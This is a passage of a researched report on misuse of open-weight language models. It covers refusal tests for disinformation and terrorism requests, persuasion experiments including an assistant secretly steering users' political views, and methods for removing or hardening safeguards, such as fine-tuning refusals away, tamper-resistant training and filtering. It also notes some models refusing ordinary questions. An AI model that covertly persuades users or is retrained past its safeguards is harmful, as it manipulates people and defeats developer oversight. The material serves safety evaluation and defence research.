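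The researchers asked each model for racist tweets and conspiracy theories, first directly and then under a pretext, such as a fictional narrator or a work of art. Dolly and Zephyr complied with the direct requests and most of the indirect ones. Zephyr's tweets were coherent and had fitting hashtags, while Dolly's were clumsy and often the wrong length. Zephyr added a warning to one answer but still wrote what was requested. Falcon tended to repeat the question or go off topic.

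Falcon produced the least harmful text of the three, but its answers were so confused that the cause may have been lack of ability rather than refusal. This problem is common in refusal tests. A model that fails for lack of ability may succeed in its next version, so its failures are weak evidence about its safeguards.

The test used only six direct requests per model, too few to give reliable rates, and all three models are now obsolete. Giannaccini and Kleineidam concluded that developers should test models more thoroughly before releasing them.

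### Thirteen models and a fake election story

Williams, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, ran a much larger test, which the journal PLOS One published in 2025. They wrote 2,200 requests that someone running an influence operation in Britain might make. Half concerned false voting information, such as a changed election date, and half concerned invented stories about members of parliament. The requests covered four stages of an operation:

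1. a news article making the claim
2. a biography for a fake social media account
3. a post from that account complaining about the news
4. a reply agreeing with the post.

The researchers sent these requests to 13 models released between 2019 and 2024. One of the 13, GPT-3.5 Turbo, also sorted all the answers into refusals, half-hearted answers that avoided doing what was asked, incoherent answers and compliant ones. The researchers checked 100 of its decisions by hand and found it reliable at recognising refusals.

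Only three models refused more than 10% of the requests in either half of the test: Llama 2 and Gemma, which are open-weight, and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which is closed. GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed) and Mistral (open-weight) refused none. Across all 13 models, the refusal rate was 12.4% for stories about politicians and 6.8% for voting information.

The three models that did refuse were inconsistent. They refused more requests to write as a right-wing person than as a left-wing one. They refused most often when the target was a Labour woman and least often when it was a Conservative man. Llama 2 and Gemma also refused some of the 50 ordinary election questions that the researchers included for comparison. In the journal version, Williams and colleagues note that some refusals of ordinary questions occurred because the model lacked up-to-date information, not for safety reasons.

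Many of these requests were harmless on their own, so low refusal rates do not necessarily show that safety training failed. One request asked for the biography of a left-wing resident of a particular town, and one of the invented stories was that a politician had approved a nuclear power station. Williams and colleagues do not argue that models should refuse everything on their list, and a model that did would be of little use to novelists and campaign volunteers.

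The harm comes from combining the biography with a false story and an account that pretends to be a real person. A model that handles one request at a time cannot detect this, but a company running a closed model might notice hundreds of similar biographies coming from one customer. For this kind of propaganda, open weights therefore help operators more by keeping their requests out of a company's logs than by letting them remove the refusals. DCWeekly's operators had little trouble with refusals even with a closed model.

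### Whether readers could tell

Williams and colleagues then tested whether people could recognise the models' writing. They recruited 2,340 British adults and showed each of them a mix of text, half written by one model and half by people. Participants labelled each item as human or AI.

For nine of the 13 models, participants labelled more than half of the AI text as human. The share was highest for Llama 3, an open-weight model with 70 billion weights, at 62%, followed by Gemini at 59%. Participants labelled the text from these two models as human more often than the human-written text shown alongside it. Some open-weight models small enough to run on a personal computer, including Phi-2, passed as human about as often as GPT-4. Age, education and political views made little difference to how well participants told AI text from human text.

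The models were less convincing on local matters. Londoners who read text about a changed election date in London labelled 44% of the AI text as human on average, compared with 53% and 48% in the two experiments about a politician.

The test was hard for the models in one respect, because participants knew that some of the text came from AI and could compare 15 items by the same model at each stage. People scrolling through social media are not usually looking for machine-written posts. But most items were only a sentence or two, which gave participants few clues. The models were compared with human-written texts from another research team, not with the work of professional propagandists.

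The study also compared the monthly cost of publishing ten articles a day. A Chinese content company would charge about $4,500, Llama 3 on rented hardware would cost $9, and Gemini, through Google's paid service, would cost 30 cents. Because the self-hosted model was thirty times as expensive as the closed one, a small operation would need another reason to choose it, such as keeping its activity out of Google's records.

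### Requests for help with an attack

The models in that study are now more than two years old. A more recent test is the pilot benchmark announced in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) by Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that helps governments and technology companies respond to terrorist activity online. The pilot covered 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 answers to requests that a terrorist might make.

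The models fully refused 57% of the time. Another 15% of answers began with a refusal or warning but then supplied the content. Software that only looked for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would probably count both groups as refusals and report a rate of 72%. About a third of all answers gave an attacker useful help beyond what a web search easily finds. That leaves roughly one answer in ten that supplied something but was not much use.

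Refusals depended heavily on the stated purpose. The models complied with 17% of requests that openly mentioned causing harm, but with 42% when the same technical content was requested for research. Developers want their models to help real researchers, and a model can't check who is typing. The provider of a closed model can ask users to prove they are researchers, but nobody asks this of people who host a model themselves.

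Refusal rates also varied by subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons and obtaining guns. Tech Against Terrorism suggests that developers extend refusal training beyond the most recognisable threats.

### Stripped models and intact ones

Of the 27 models in the pilot, two were stripped models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Someone using them would hardly need to pretend a request was for research. If the requests were spread evenly, each model received about 90, so the true rates could differ from these by several points, but not by enough to change that conclusion.

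The pilot tested only two of the thousands of stripped models in circulation. Even a stripped model that complies with every request may do the work badly, as Recorded Future suspected of the models behind CopyCop.

Among models with intact safeguards, the open-weight ones were not consistently less safe than the closed ones. Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, which is open-weight, ranked as the safest, with the Chinese developer MiniMax close behind. The two models stripped of their safeguards and two models from Mistral ranked lowest. The pilot included only four closed models, so it could easily have missed a modest difference between the groups, but the groups clearly overlapped a lot.

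Falcon3's position may not be entirely due to good safeguards. Tech Against Terrorism argues that a safety rating should reflect how much an answer helps an attacker, not just how often a model refuses. If its ranking works that way, a weaker model could do well because its answers are less useful, as the older Falcon did in Berlin. The ranking also describes the models as their developers released them. Most people use them that way, but a terrorist might not, since anyone who downloads Falcon3 can try to remove its refusals.

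The pilot has other limits. Each request was a single message in English, with no second attempt after a refusal, so a persistent user would probably get more. The pilot covered only 26 of the about 150 types of misuse Tech Against Terrorism has identified, and focused more on attack planning than on propaganda. Models may well refuse requests for political posts less often, because such posts look like ordinary opinion. Tech Against Terrorism also offers to build its list of misuse types into developers' tests, which gives it some interest in finding gaps.

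### Training a small open model to persuade

A model that agrees to write propaganda may not persuade anyone with it. The largest study of persuasion to include open-weight models is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025). In the study, 76,977 British adults each chatted with one of 19 models about a political issue. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The results below are the number of points by which a model changed people's agreement, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

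Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, but how developers trained them after the initial stage mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, about the same size, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points. The researchers estimated that training a model with a hundred times as much computing power would increase its persuasiveness by slightly less than that.

They then tried to make two versions of Llama 3.1 more persuasive. Fine-tuning them to imitate about 9,000 successful conversations had almost no effect. Adding a scoring model worked much better. They trained this model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would move the participant's opinion. At every turn, Llama wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant received the one with the highest score.

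This raised the smallest Llama, with 8 billion weights, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger closed model. Someone with an ordinary graphics card could, in principle, have matched a leading model that was less than a year old. But the leading models had become more persuasive by then, and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o reached nearly 12 points.

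The method also depended on a closed model, because the scoring model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. A propagandist who copied them exactly would have to send every conversation to OpenAI. An open-weight scoring model might work as well, but the researchers did not test one. The propagandist would also need tens of thousands of conversations, each with a measurement of how much the participant's opinion changed, and those are expensive to collect. If someone published an open scoring model, other people could use it without repeating that work.

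### What made the models persuasive

Telling models to provide facts and evidence worked best, making them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions based on psychological techniques, such as telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values, were less effective. Each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.3 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, although personalisation clearly raised click rates in the phishing experiments.

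Many of the claims were false. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, the share of its claims that fact-checking rated as accurate fell from 78% to 62%. But the falsehoods don't seem to explain why people were persuaded. When the researchers told the largest Llama to make things up, it produced slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A propagandist arguing about policy may therefore gain little from a model that will fabricate claims, although an invented scandal depends entirely on fabrication.

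Most of the campaigns described so far published articles and posts rather than holding long conversations. The researchers also had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message, and found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive. This implies that the message alone moved people by about 7 points, roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. Earlier, smaller experiments had not found a clear advantage for conversation.

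*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also found that small open-weight models could compete with larger ones. Qwen3-32b, which has 32 billion weights, was among the most successful at changing a simulated voter's position, alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, played the voter, so the result may not carry over to people.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

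A persuasive effect of 9 or 10 points is hard to interpret without knowing how persuasive a skilled person could be. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in experiments with 6,923 people. In three of these experiments, either an AI model or a person tried to change participants' minds about a British policy in a text conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

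| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without those limits | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. This helped a little at most. Debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' pace, it lost its advantage and did no better than the coached debaters. The limits cut the checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. People were also very poor at noticing wrong claims,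 whoever made them.

All the AI models in these experiments were closed, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The explanation for their success should also apply to open-weight models, which can write quickly and at length too. The 2025 experiments used a similar scale, and the small Llama's 6 points would fall between the online workers and the canvassers in the table. Its 9 points with the scoring model would put it level with the debaters. The comparison is rough because the two studies covered different issues.

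The conditions favored the AI in some ways. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the humans' messages, but an employee of a real influence operation could paste in prepared arguments. Canvassers also usually talk to people rather than type.

In a fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21 pence. Donations are better evidence than questionnaire answers because people gave up real money, though only a very small amount.

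Most of the effect on opinions had disappeared when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and Claude was the most persuasive.

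### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all of these experiments, researchers paid people to take part in a conversation or read a message. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

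For the next eight weeks, the assistant secretly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It had instructions to raise the subject only when it fitted naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs. Other participants used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about the policy.

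| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in the share supporting a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Plausible range for that share | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

Positive numbers in the table indicate a change in the direction the chatbot argued for. The change of 1 percentage point could be due to chance, but a more sensitive measure that combined three questions showed a small effect.

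The 21 percentage points are the increase in the share of people who took the chatbot's side, while the other studies measured how far the average opinion moved, so the larger number doesn't by itself mean a larger effect. A shift of 0.49 on a scale from 1 to 5 is about 12% of the scale's length, which is close to the 13 points in the comparison with debaters.

Covert persuasion failed partly because basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the participants in the covert group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested topics for conversation, but 40% of the group still never saw basic income mentioned. The assistant raised it in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

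Low exposure only partly explains the difference. Even among people who received at least one of the assistant's covert arguments, the estimated effect was about a fifth of that of the open conversation. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words that mentioned basic income by name, compared with 212 in the open one. The open conversation also had an advantage in timing, because participants answered the questions immediately afterwards, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old.

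Participants in the covert group were slightly more likely to find the assistant biased and slightly less willing to recommend it. A company whose assistant argued more forcefully might persuade more people but would also be easier to catch.

The assistant ran on DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, and Claude Sonnet 5, a closed one. In a separate survey experiment, both models strongly shifted people's views when they argued openly about basic income, so the small effect over eight weeks was not caused by an inability to argue. DeepSeek's effect in the survey was about two-thirds the size of Claude's, which suggests that a propagandist using an open-weight model would keep most of the persuasive power of a closed one.

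Velez and colleagues were mainly interested in whether an AI company could manipulate its own users. Someone spreading propaganda with a downloaded model usually has a harder task because they lack a chatbot that thousands of people already use every day.

### Why paid experiments overstate the effect

To be persuaded, people must receive a message and then accept it. Paid experiments ensure that participants receive the message and measure whether they accept it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) note in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion relies on such "enforced exposure".

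Suppose 100,000 people see a link to an article on a fake news site and 1% of them open it. If the article moves its 1,000 readers by 7 points, as a 200-word message did in the 2025 study, the average change across all 100,000 people is 0.07 points. In that study, about 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the article's effect faded at the same rate, the average change after a month would be about 0.03 points. A more persuasive model might double these figures, but getting ten times as many people to open the link would multiply them by ten.

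People who choose to read political content also differ from people in an experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that models moved people who initially disagreed by 15 points on average, compared with 9 points for all participants. Outside an experiment, people who disagree are probably the least likely to open an article that attacks their views. Someone who clicks on a story accusing Zelensky of corruption may well have believed it already. And people who bring up politics with a chatbot tend to be the most politically engaged, and their opinions are hard to change. Such conversations are rare anyway. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in late September 2026, a few weeks before the midterms, elections and voting accounted for about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude.

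Participants in the 2025 study could have stopped after two exchanges without losing any pay, yet they continued for seven on average. This may mean that people enjoy arguing with an AI more than researchers expected. But the participants had already set aside the time and agreed to answer questions, and the researchers doubt that many people would voluntarily hold long political discussions with AI.

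In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that, once the cost of reaching people is included, changing one voter's mind would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with ordinary campaigning. That saving is much smaller than the fall in the cost of writing. They also found that ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand to large numbers of voters.

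Velez and colleagues point out that even the small average change they found could affect a close election. Their experiment and the others mostly measured opinions about policy, whereas many of CopyCop's stories accuse a particular person of something that never happened. A reader might believe such an accusation from a headline, without any argument.

Some propaganda also reaches people who never chose to read it. The Iranian agents tagged journalists and politicians in comments, which those people could see without opening a fake newspaper. Such comments are usually far shorter than the messages and conversations in these experiments, so the results are little guide to how much a thousand comments would change anyone's mind.

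## Building safeguards into the weights

Small open-weight models can already persuade people, so a developer that publishes one has a reason to limit what strangers can do with it. Any safeguard that comes with the download has to be part of the weights, and anyone who has the weights can retrain them. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives such retraining.

Researchers have tried two main approaches: training a finished model to withstand tampering, and leaving dangerous material out of its training data so that there is nothing to recover. They have tested both mainly on weapons-related knowledge. Propaganda and phishing are harder to prevent in these ways because they require very little special knowledge.

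### Why refusals come off so easily

A language model acquires most of its abilities during pretraining, when the developer trains it on an enormous collection of text. Refusal training comes later and is much shorter. It teaches the model to decline certain requests but doesn't remove the abilities needed to fulfill them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues (2023), who called the result of such late training a "wrapper" around the model's abilities. Removing the wrapper takes little training because the model doesn't have to learn anything new.

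In unlearning, the developer tries to go further by training a finished model to lose its knowledge of a subject, for example by scrambling its internal response to texts about that subject while leaving its response to other texts unchanged. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, report that a small amount of further training can reverse unlearning. If that training doesn't teach the subject again, the model must have kept the knowledge. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, examined two methods meant to remove harmful information and concluded that the information was still in the models.

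### Training against simulated tampering

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed a method called TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. The developer repeatedly attacks its own model during training and adjusts the weights so that the attack would achieve less. For dangerous knowledge, it works roughly like this:

1. Start with a model that has already been through unlearning.
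2. Copy the weights and train the copy on the forbidden subject for 64 steps, as an attacker might. A step is one small adjustment of the weights.
3. Measure how far the safeguard has failed in the copy.
4. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage to the safeguard.
5. In the same adjustment, keep the model's behaviour on ordinary text close to what it was.
6. Repeat with other simulated attacks, 750 times in all.

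Training therefore looks for the weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

a × average of F(attack(θ)) + b × D(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, F measures how badly the safeguard has failed, and D measures the damage to ordinary abilities. The developer chooses a and b to set how much each part counts. Ordinary refusal training is designed to reduce F(θ), the failure of the model as released, and does not account for what happens after someone alters it.

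Suppose one version of a model scores 0.9 for failure after tampering and 0.1 for damage, while another scores 0.4 and 0.5. With a = 4 and b = 1, the values the researchers used for biology, the totals are 3.7 and 2.1. Training would favour the second version, although it is worse at ordinary tasks.

The researchers first chose F to make the attacked copy's predictions about dangerous texts as wrong as possible, but this disrupted only the beginning of the simulated attack. They got better results with an F that rewarded uncertainty, so that the attacked copy would give every possible next word about the same probability.

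TAR was tested on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, using WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%.

| Measure | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 without a safeguard | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| Best earlier method, after tampering | 61.3% | 44.3% | 41.3% |
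| TAR, before tampering | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| TAR, after tampering | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Ordinary knowledge without a safeguard | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| Ordinary knowledge with TAR | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

In the first four rows, lower scores are better. The scores after tampering are averages over up to 26 simulated attacks, most of them 500 steps long. By this measure, TAR was a big improvement on earlier methods, which lost most of their effect. But it lowered the model's score on questions about ordinary subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

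Tamirisa and colleagues also used TAR to make refusals more durable, which is closer to what a defence against propaganda would need. The improvement was much smaller. After tampering, harmful requests succeeded 72.5% of the time with ordinary Llama 3 and 63.9% with the TAR version. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

Other researchers have since developed many variations. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed fifteen defences in *A Few Steps Further* and found two broad strategies. Most defences, like TAR, are designed to stop harmful retraining from working. A few let it work but are designed to ruin the model's general ability in the process, leaving the attacker with a model that will comply with harmful requests but is no longer much use.

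With both strategies, the developer has to guess what attackers will do and can't change the defence after release, while attackers can study the published model before deciding how much effort to spend. In later tests, most of these defences delayed harmful retraining but did not prevent it. Zloczower and colleagues retrained defended models in 72 runs, and each time the model ended up more harmful than it was at release. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found no model among 21 whose safeguards held.

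One defence was a partial exception. It kept one of the four models that Zloczower and colleagues used from becoming very harmful, but that model initially averaged 43% on tests of general ability, compared with 66% for the undefended version.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous biology in the first place. They worked at the UK's AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, the group that released GPT-J. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. Some models learned from the full collection and others from a filtered one. The filter had two stages:

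1. Software searched every document for terms on a blocklist. The researchers had used a language model to compile the list from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look.
2. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the rest. It kept those that only shared some vocabulary with dangerous biology and rejected those that were really about it.

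The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. Using the classifier in the final stage reduced the share removed to 5.0%, because it classified nearly half of the flagged documents as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

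The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the biology test that didn't show them the possible answers. The researchers then retrained them on about 300 million tokens of biology text in 10,000 steps. The models still substantially resisted the retraining, withstanding more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. They also still lacked the biology knowledge after retraining on unrelated text.

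O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of general ability on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects outside biology. They caution that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss. The models were weaker than other open models of their size and couldn't hold a conversation, so the experiment doesn't show how filtering would affect a leading model.

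The amount of retraining is less impressive given how little it cost. It took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates at around $200. O'Brien and colleagues agree that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands. They think the greater obstacle is finding good training material. The WMDP questions and their accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to put together.

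That obstacle barely exists for propaganda or phishing. Dougan wanted articles from TASS, which publishes them every day, and anyone with an email account has examples of phishing.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using facts that the user supplies, and this gap affects propaganda even more. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and put them to the models twice, first alone and then with a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when given the passage. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of the subject reduced this problem, but no combination of safeguards withstood every attack.

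The researchers consider the gap less serious than it sounds for biological weapons, because people who can find the right passage could read it without a model's help. But CopyCop's operators gave their model an existing article and asked for a slanted version. In the German phishing experiment, the software searched for facts about each person and passed them to the model. In both cases the model was given the facts and only had to do the writing, so it would have made little difference whether it already knew them.

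O'Brien and colleagues tried to improve on filtering by mixing false information about biological threats into the training data, hoping that the model would learn the wrong facts, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. Casper and colleagues suggested that training for tamper resistance might work better during pretraining than afterwards.

In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi tested a version of this idea in *DETER*. They filtered medical texts out of the training data and regularly trained the model to get worse at predicting such texts while it learned everything else. To bring a model with a billion weights level with an unfiltered one, an attacker would then need over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. That is a large gain, but the model was small, and medicine is again a subject with its own vocabulary and literature.

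### How to measure durability

Developers want their defences to look strong, and small choices in how a defence is tested can greatly affect the result. Qi and colleagues repeated tests of TAR and another defence and found that both could appear much more durable than they were. They recommend that developers state exactly which kinds of tampering a defence is supposed to withstand. Safes are already rated this way. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can resist an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, but it does not cover longer attacks.

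A single test run is weak evidence because retraining involves chance, so the same attack can fail once and succeed the next time. Qi and colleagues therefore ran each attack five times. They also object to averaging results across attacks. If 26 attacks leave a model's score at 28%, close to guessing, and two others raise it to 65%, the average is 31%, which makes the safeguard look successful. But an attacker needs only one method that works, so the worst result matters more than the average.

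Evaluators also have to check that a model with a low score lacks the knowledge. An early version of TAR scored about 25% on the biology questions but more than 45% when Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in an ordinary chat format. A score can also overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that someone who always picked the longest answer would get 46% on the standard biology test without knowing any biology, so they removed the questions that models could guess.

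Evaluators can easily miss side effects if they look only at the subject the defence is meant to block. Qi and colleagues found that a later version of TAR had become overly cautious about harmless biology questions and answered some harmful requests on other subjects that the original Llama would have refused.

Retraining can also remove a model's refusals but leave it too damaged to be useful. To exclude such cases, Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. *TamperTest*, another set of tools for such evaluations, tracks safety and ability throughout retraining, not just before and after. Zloczower and colleagues did the same, and also retrained an undefended model in the same way to measure how much difference each defence made.

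All of this evidence comes from testing what happens when someone tries to remove a safeguard. A defence could pass all of these tests for biology without making propaganda any harder to write.

### What would a filter have to remove?

Dangerous biology is fairly easy to filter because it is a narrow subject with unusual words, and most people never need it. Suppose instead that a developer wanted to publish a model that couldn't write a false local news story, such as one claiming that a small town's mayor had secretly sold the public swimming pool to her brother.

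| What the story needs | What the developer would have to remove | Who would lose out |
|---|---|---|
| A headline, a summary and quotations in the style of a newspaper | News articles | Local papers, press officers, people who want the news summarised |
| A believable account of how a council sells property | Council minutes, legal guides, reports of real scandals | Residents with questions, reporters investigating a real sale |
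| Invented witnesses who sound like real people | Novels, plays and film scripts | Novelists, teachers, game designers |
| An indignant tone | Opinion columns, speeches, letters of complaint | Campaigners, people writing to their council |
| The names of the mayor, the pool and the street | Nothing that would help, since the user can supply them | |

A model trained without all this text would be useless for most writing, and removing the text still wouldn't address the lie itself. The story is false because the mayor didn't sell the pool, and the same sentences would be good journalism if the sale had happened. A classifier can identify a scientific paper about pathogens from its text, but to reject the swimming pool story it would need information about whether the sale took place.

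A developer could remove articles from its training data that fact-checkers have already shown to be false. This would help keep CopyCop's inventions out of a chatbot's answers, but the model would still learn how to write about corrupt mayors from the many true stories about them.

A blocklist wouldn't help either. The biology list flagged more than 8% of documents even though its terms were specialised, and a list containing "mayor", "council" and "sold" would flag a large share of local news.

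Phishing has the same problem, because a fake invoice reads like a real one, and many of the emails in the German experiment were conference invitations. Some of the technical work around a scam, such as writing malicious code, requires more specialised knowledge, but it overlaps with ordinary programming. Bengio and colleagues give coding as an example of an ability that is both commercially valuable and open to misuse.

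### Filtering hate speech

The results of filtering out hate speech have been discouraging so far, although it looks like a better candidate for filtering than lies because slurs are easier to recognise. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and found that they were not consistently harder to retrain for harmful purposes than unfiltered models.

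O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as being abusive. A model can't work out a laboratory method from unrelated text, but it can learn to insult people from almost any text. A user can then direct the insults at a particular group by naming it. Bengio and colleagues also report signs that filtering does less to prevent offensive text than to prevent help with weapons.

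Removing hateful text can even be counterproductive. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes models trained on clean web text mixed with posts from 4chan, the website Kilcher used as the source for GPT-4chan. Without further treatment, models trained on more 4chan posts were more toxic. But when the researchers steered the models away from toxic language, those trained on some 4chan posts became less toxic than those trained on none, though adding more posts helped only up to a point. The posts had apparently made the models better at distinguishing toxic language from other text, so it was easier to steer them away from it.

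Filtering toxic text out of training data could harm some of the people whom hate speech targets. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) cites research linking the filtering of one widely used web collection to a drop in words for groups vulnerable to discrimination. A filter that looks for slurs may also remove text by people describing abuse they have suffered. The paper also cites evidence that models trained without toxic text are worse at recognising it, so a guard model built on one might miss more of the hate speech it is supposed to block.

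### Untested on persuasion and fraud

No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether tamper-resistant training or data filtering makes a model worse at persuasion, propaganda, phishing or fraud specifically. For hate speech, the closest test is the comparison of filtered models by O'Brien and colleagues, but it covered harmful content in general.

The large evaluations of tamper resistance combine many kinds of harm. Zloczower and colleagues used 1,000 harmful requests from a range of categories and reported an average score for each model. Such an average could hide important differences between categories. In the pilot by Tech Against Terrorism, models refused requests about explosives far more often than requests about knives. A defence could get a fairly good overall score by protecting against bomb-making, even if it had no effect on fake news.

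Researchers could test this with existing methods. They could retrain a defended and an undefended model in the same way, have both write phishing emails for a large organisation's staff, and compare the click rates. For propaganda, they could measure how much each model's arguments changed readers' opinions.

Defences like TAR are likely to have disappointing results because they can only preserve refusals that a model already makes. The models that Williams and colleagues tested refused so few requests for election disinformation that making those refusals permanent would still let most requests through. Training a model to refuse more would also block legitimate writers, whose requests often look the same as malicious ones.

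Defences designed to ruin a model during harmful retraining depend on harmful training material being recognisably different from harmless material. But a newspaper that fine-tunes a model on its own archive and a propagandist who fine-tunes one on articles from a state news agency are both training a model to write news. A defence sensitive enough to stop the propagandist would probably also damage the newspaper's model.

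In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel acknowledge the criticism of tamper-resistant methods but argue that it is "far too early to dismiss their efficacy" and call for more investment. For weapons knowledge, the progress from TAR to *DETER* supports their argument. More investment would help less against propaganda, because even a perfect method works only if there is something it can remove without making the model useless to everyone else.

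Durable safeguards could still prevent some harm from malicious text, because some people weaken a model's refusals by accident. Qi and colleagues point out that a defence too weak to stop a determined attacker may still survive ordinary fine-tuning. A bank that trains an open model on its own customer emails can damage the model's refusals without noticing. If the refusals survived, the bank's chatbot would be more likely to turn down a customer who asked it to write a message pretending to be from the tax office.

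## Marking text so that its source can be recognised

A developer that can't stop an open-weight model from writing propaganda might still be able to make the text recognisable. One way is a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers don't notice but software can detect. Some companies already watermark the text of their closed models, and the EU's AI Act includes a duty to mark AI-generated content. With an open-weight model, the developer has to build the pattern into the weights, where users can damage it without knowing it is there.

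### How a standard watermark works

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score at each step, and separate software then picks one, partly at random. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, showed how to hide a pattern in those picks:

1. Use the previous token and a secret rule to set a random number generator.
2. Have the generator divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list.
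3. Raise the scores of the green tokens a little.
4. Pick the next token as usual.

The lists change at every step, so no word is favoured throughout the text. If "discuss" and "consider" would fit equally well and only "consider" is green, the software is more likely to pick "consider". After "Barack" it will almost always pick "Obama", even if "Obama" is on the red list, because every other token is far less likely.

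The detector doesn't need the model. It uses the secret rule to recreate the lists and counts the green tokens. A person who doesn't know the lists will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts, while watermarked text has too many. The detector measures the excess like this:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

T is the number of tokens in the text, g is the number of green tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The numerator is the difference between the actual count of green tokens and the count expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of random variation in that count.

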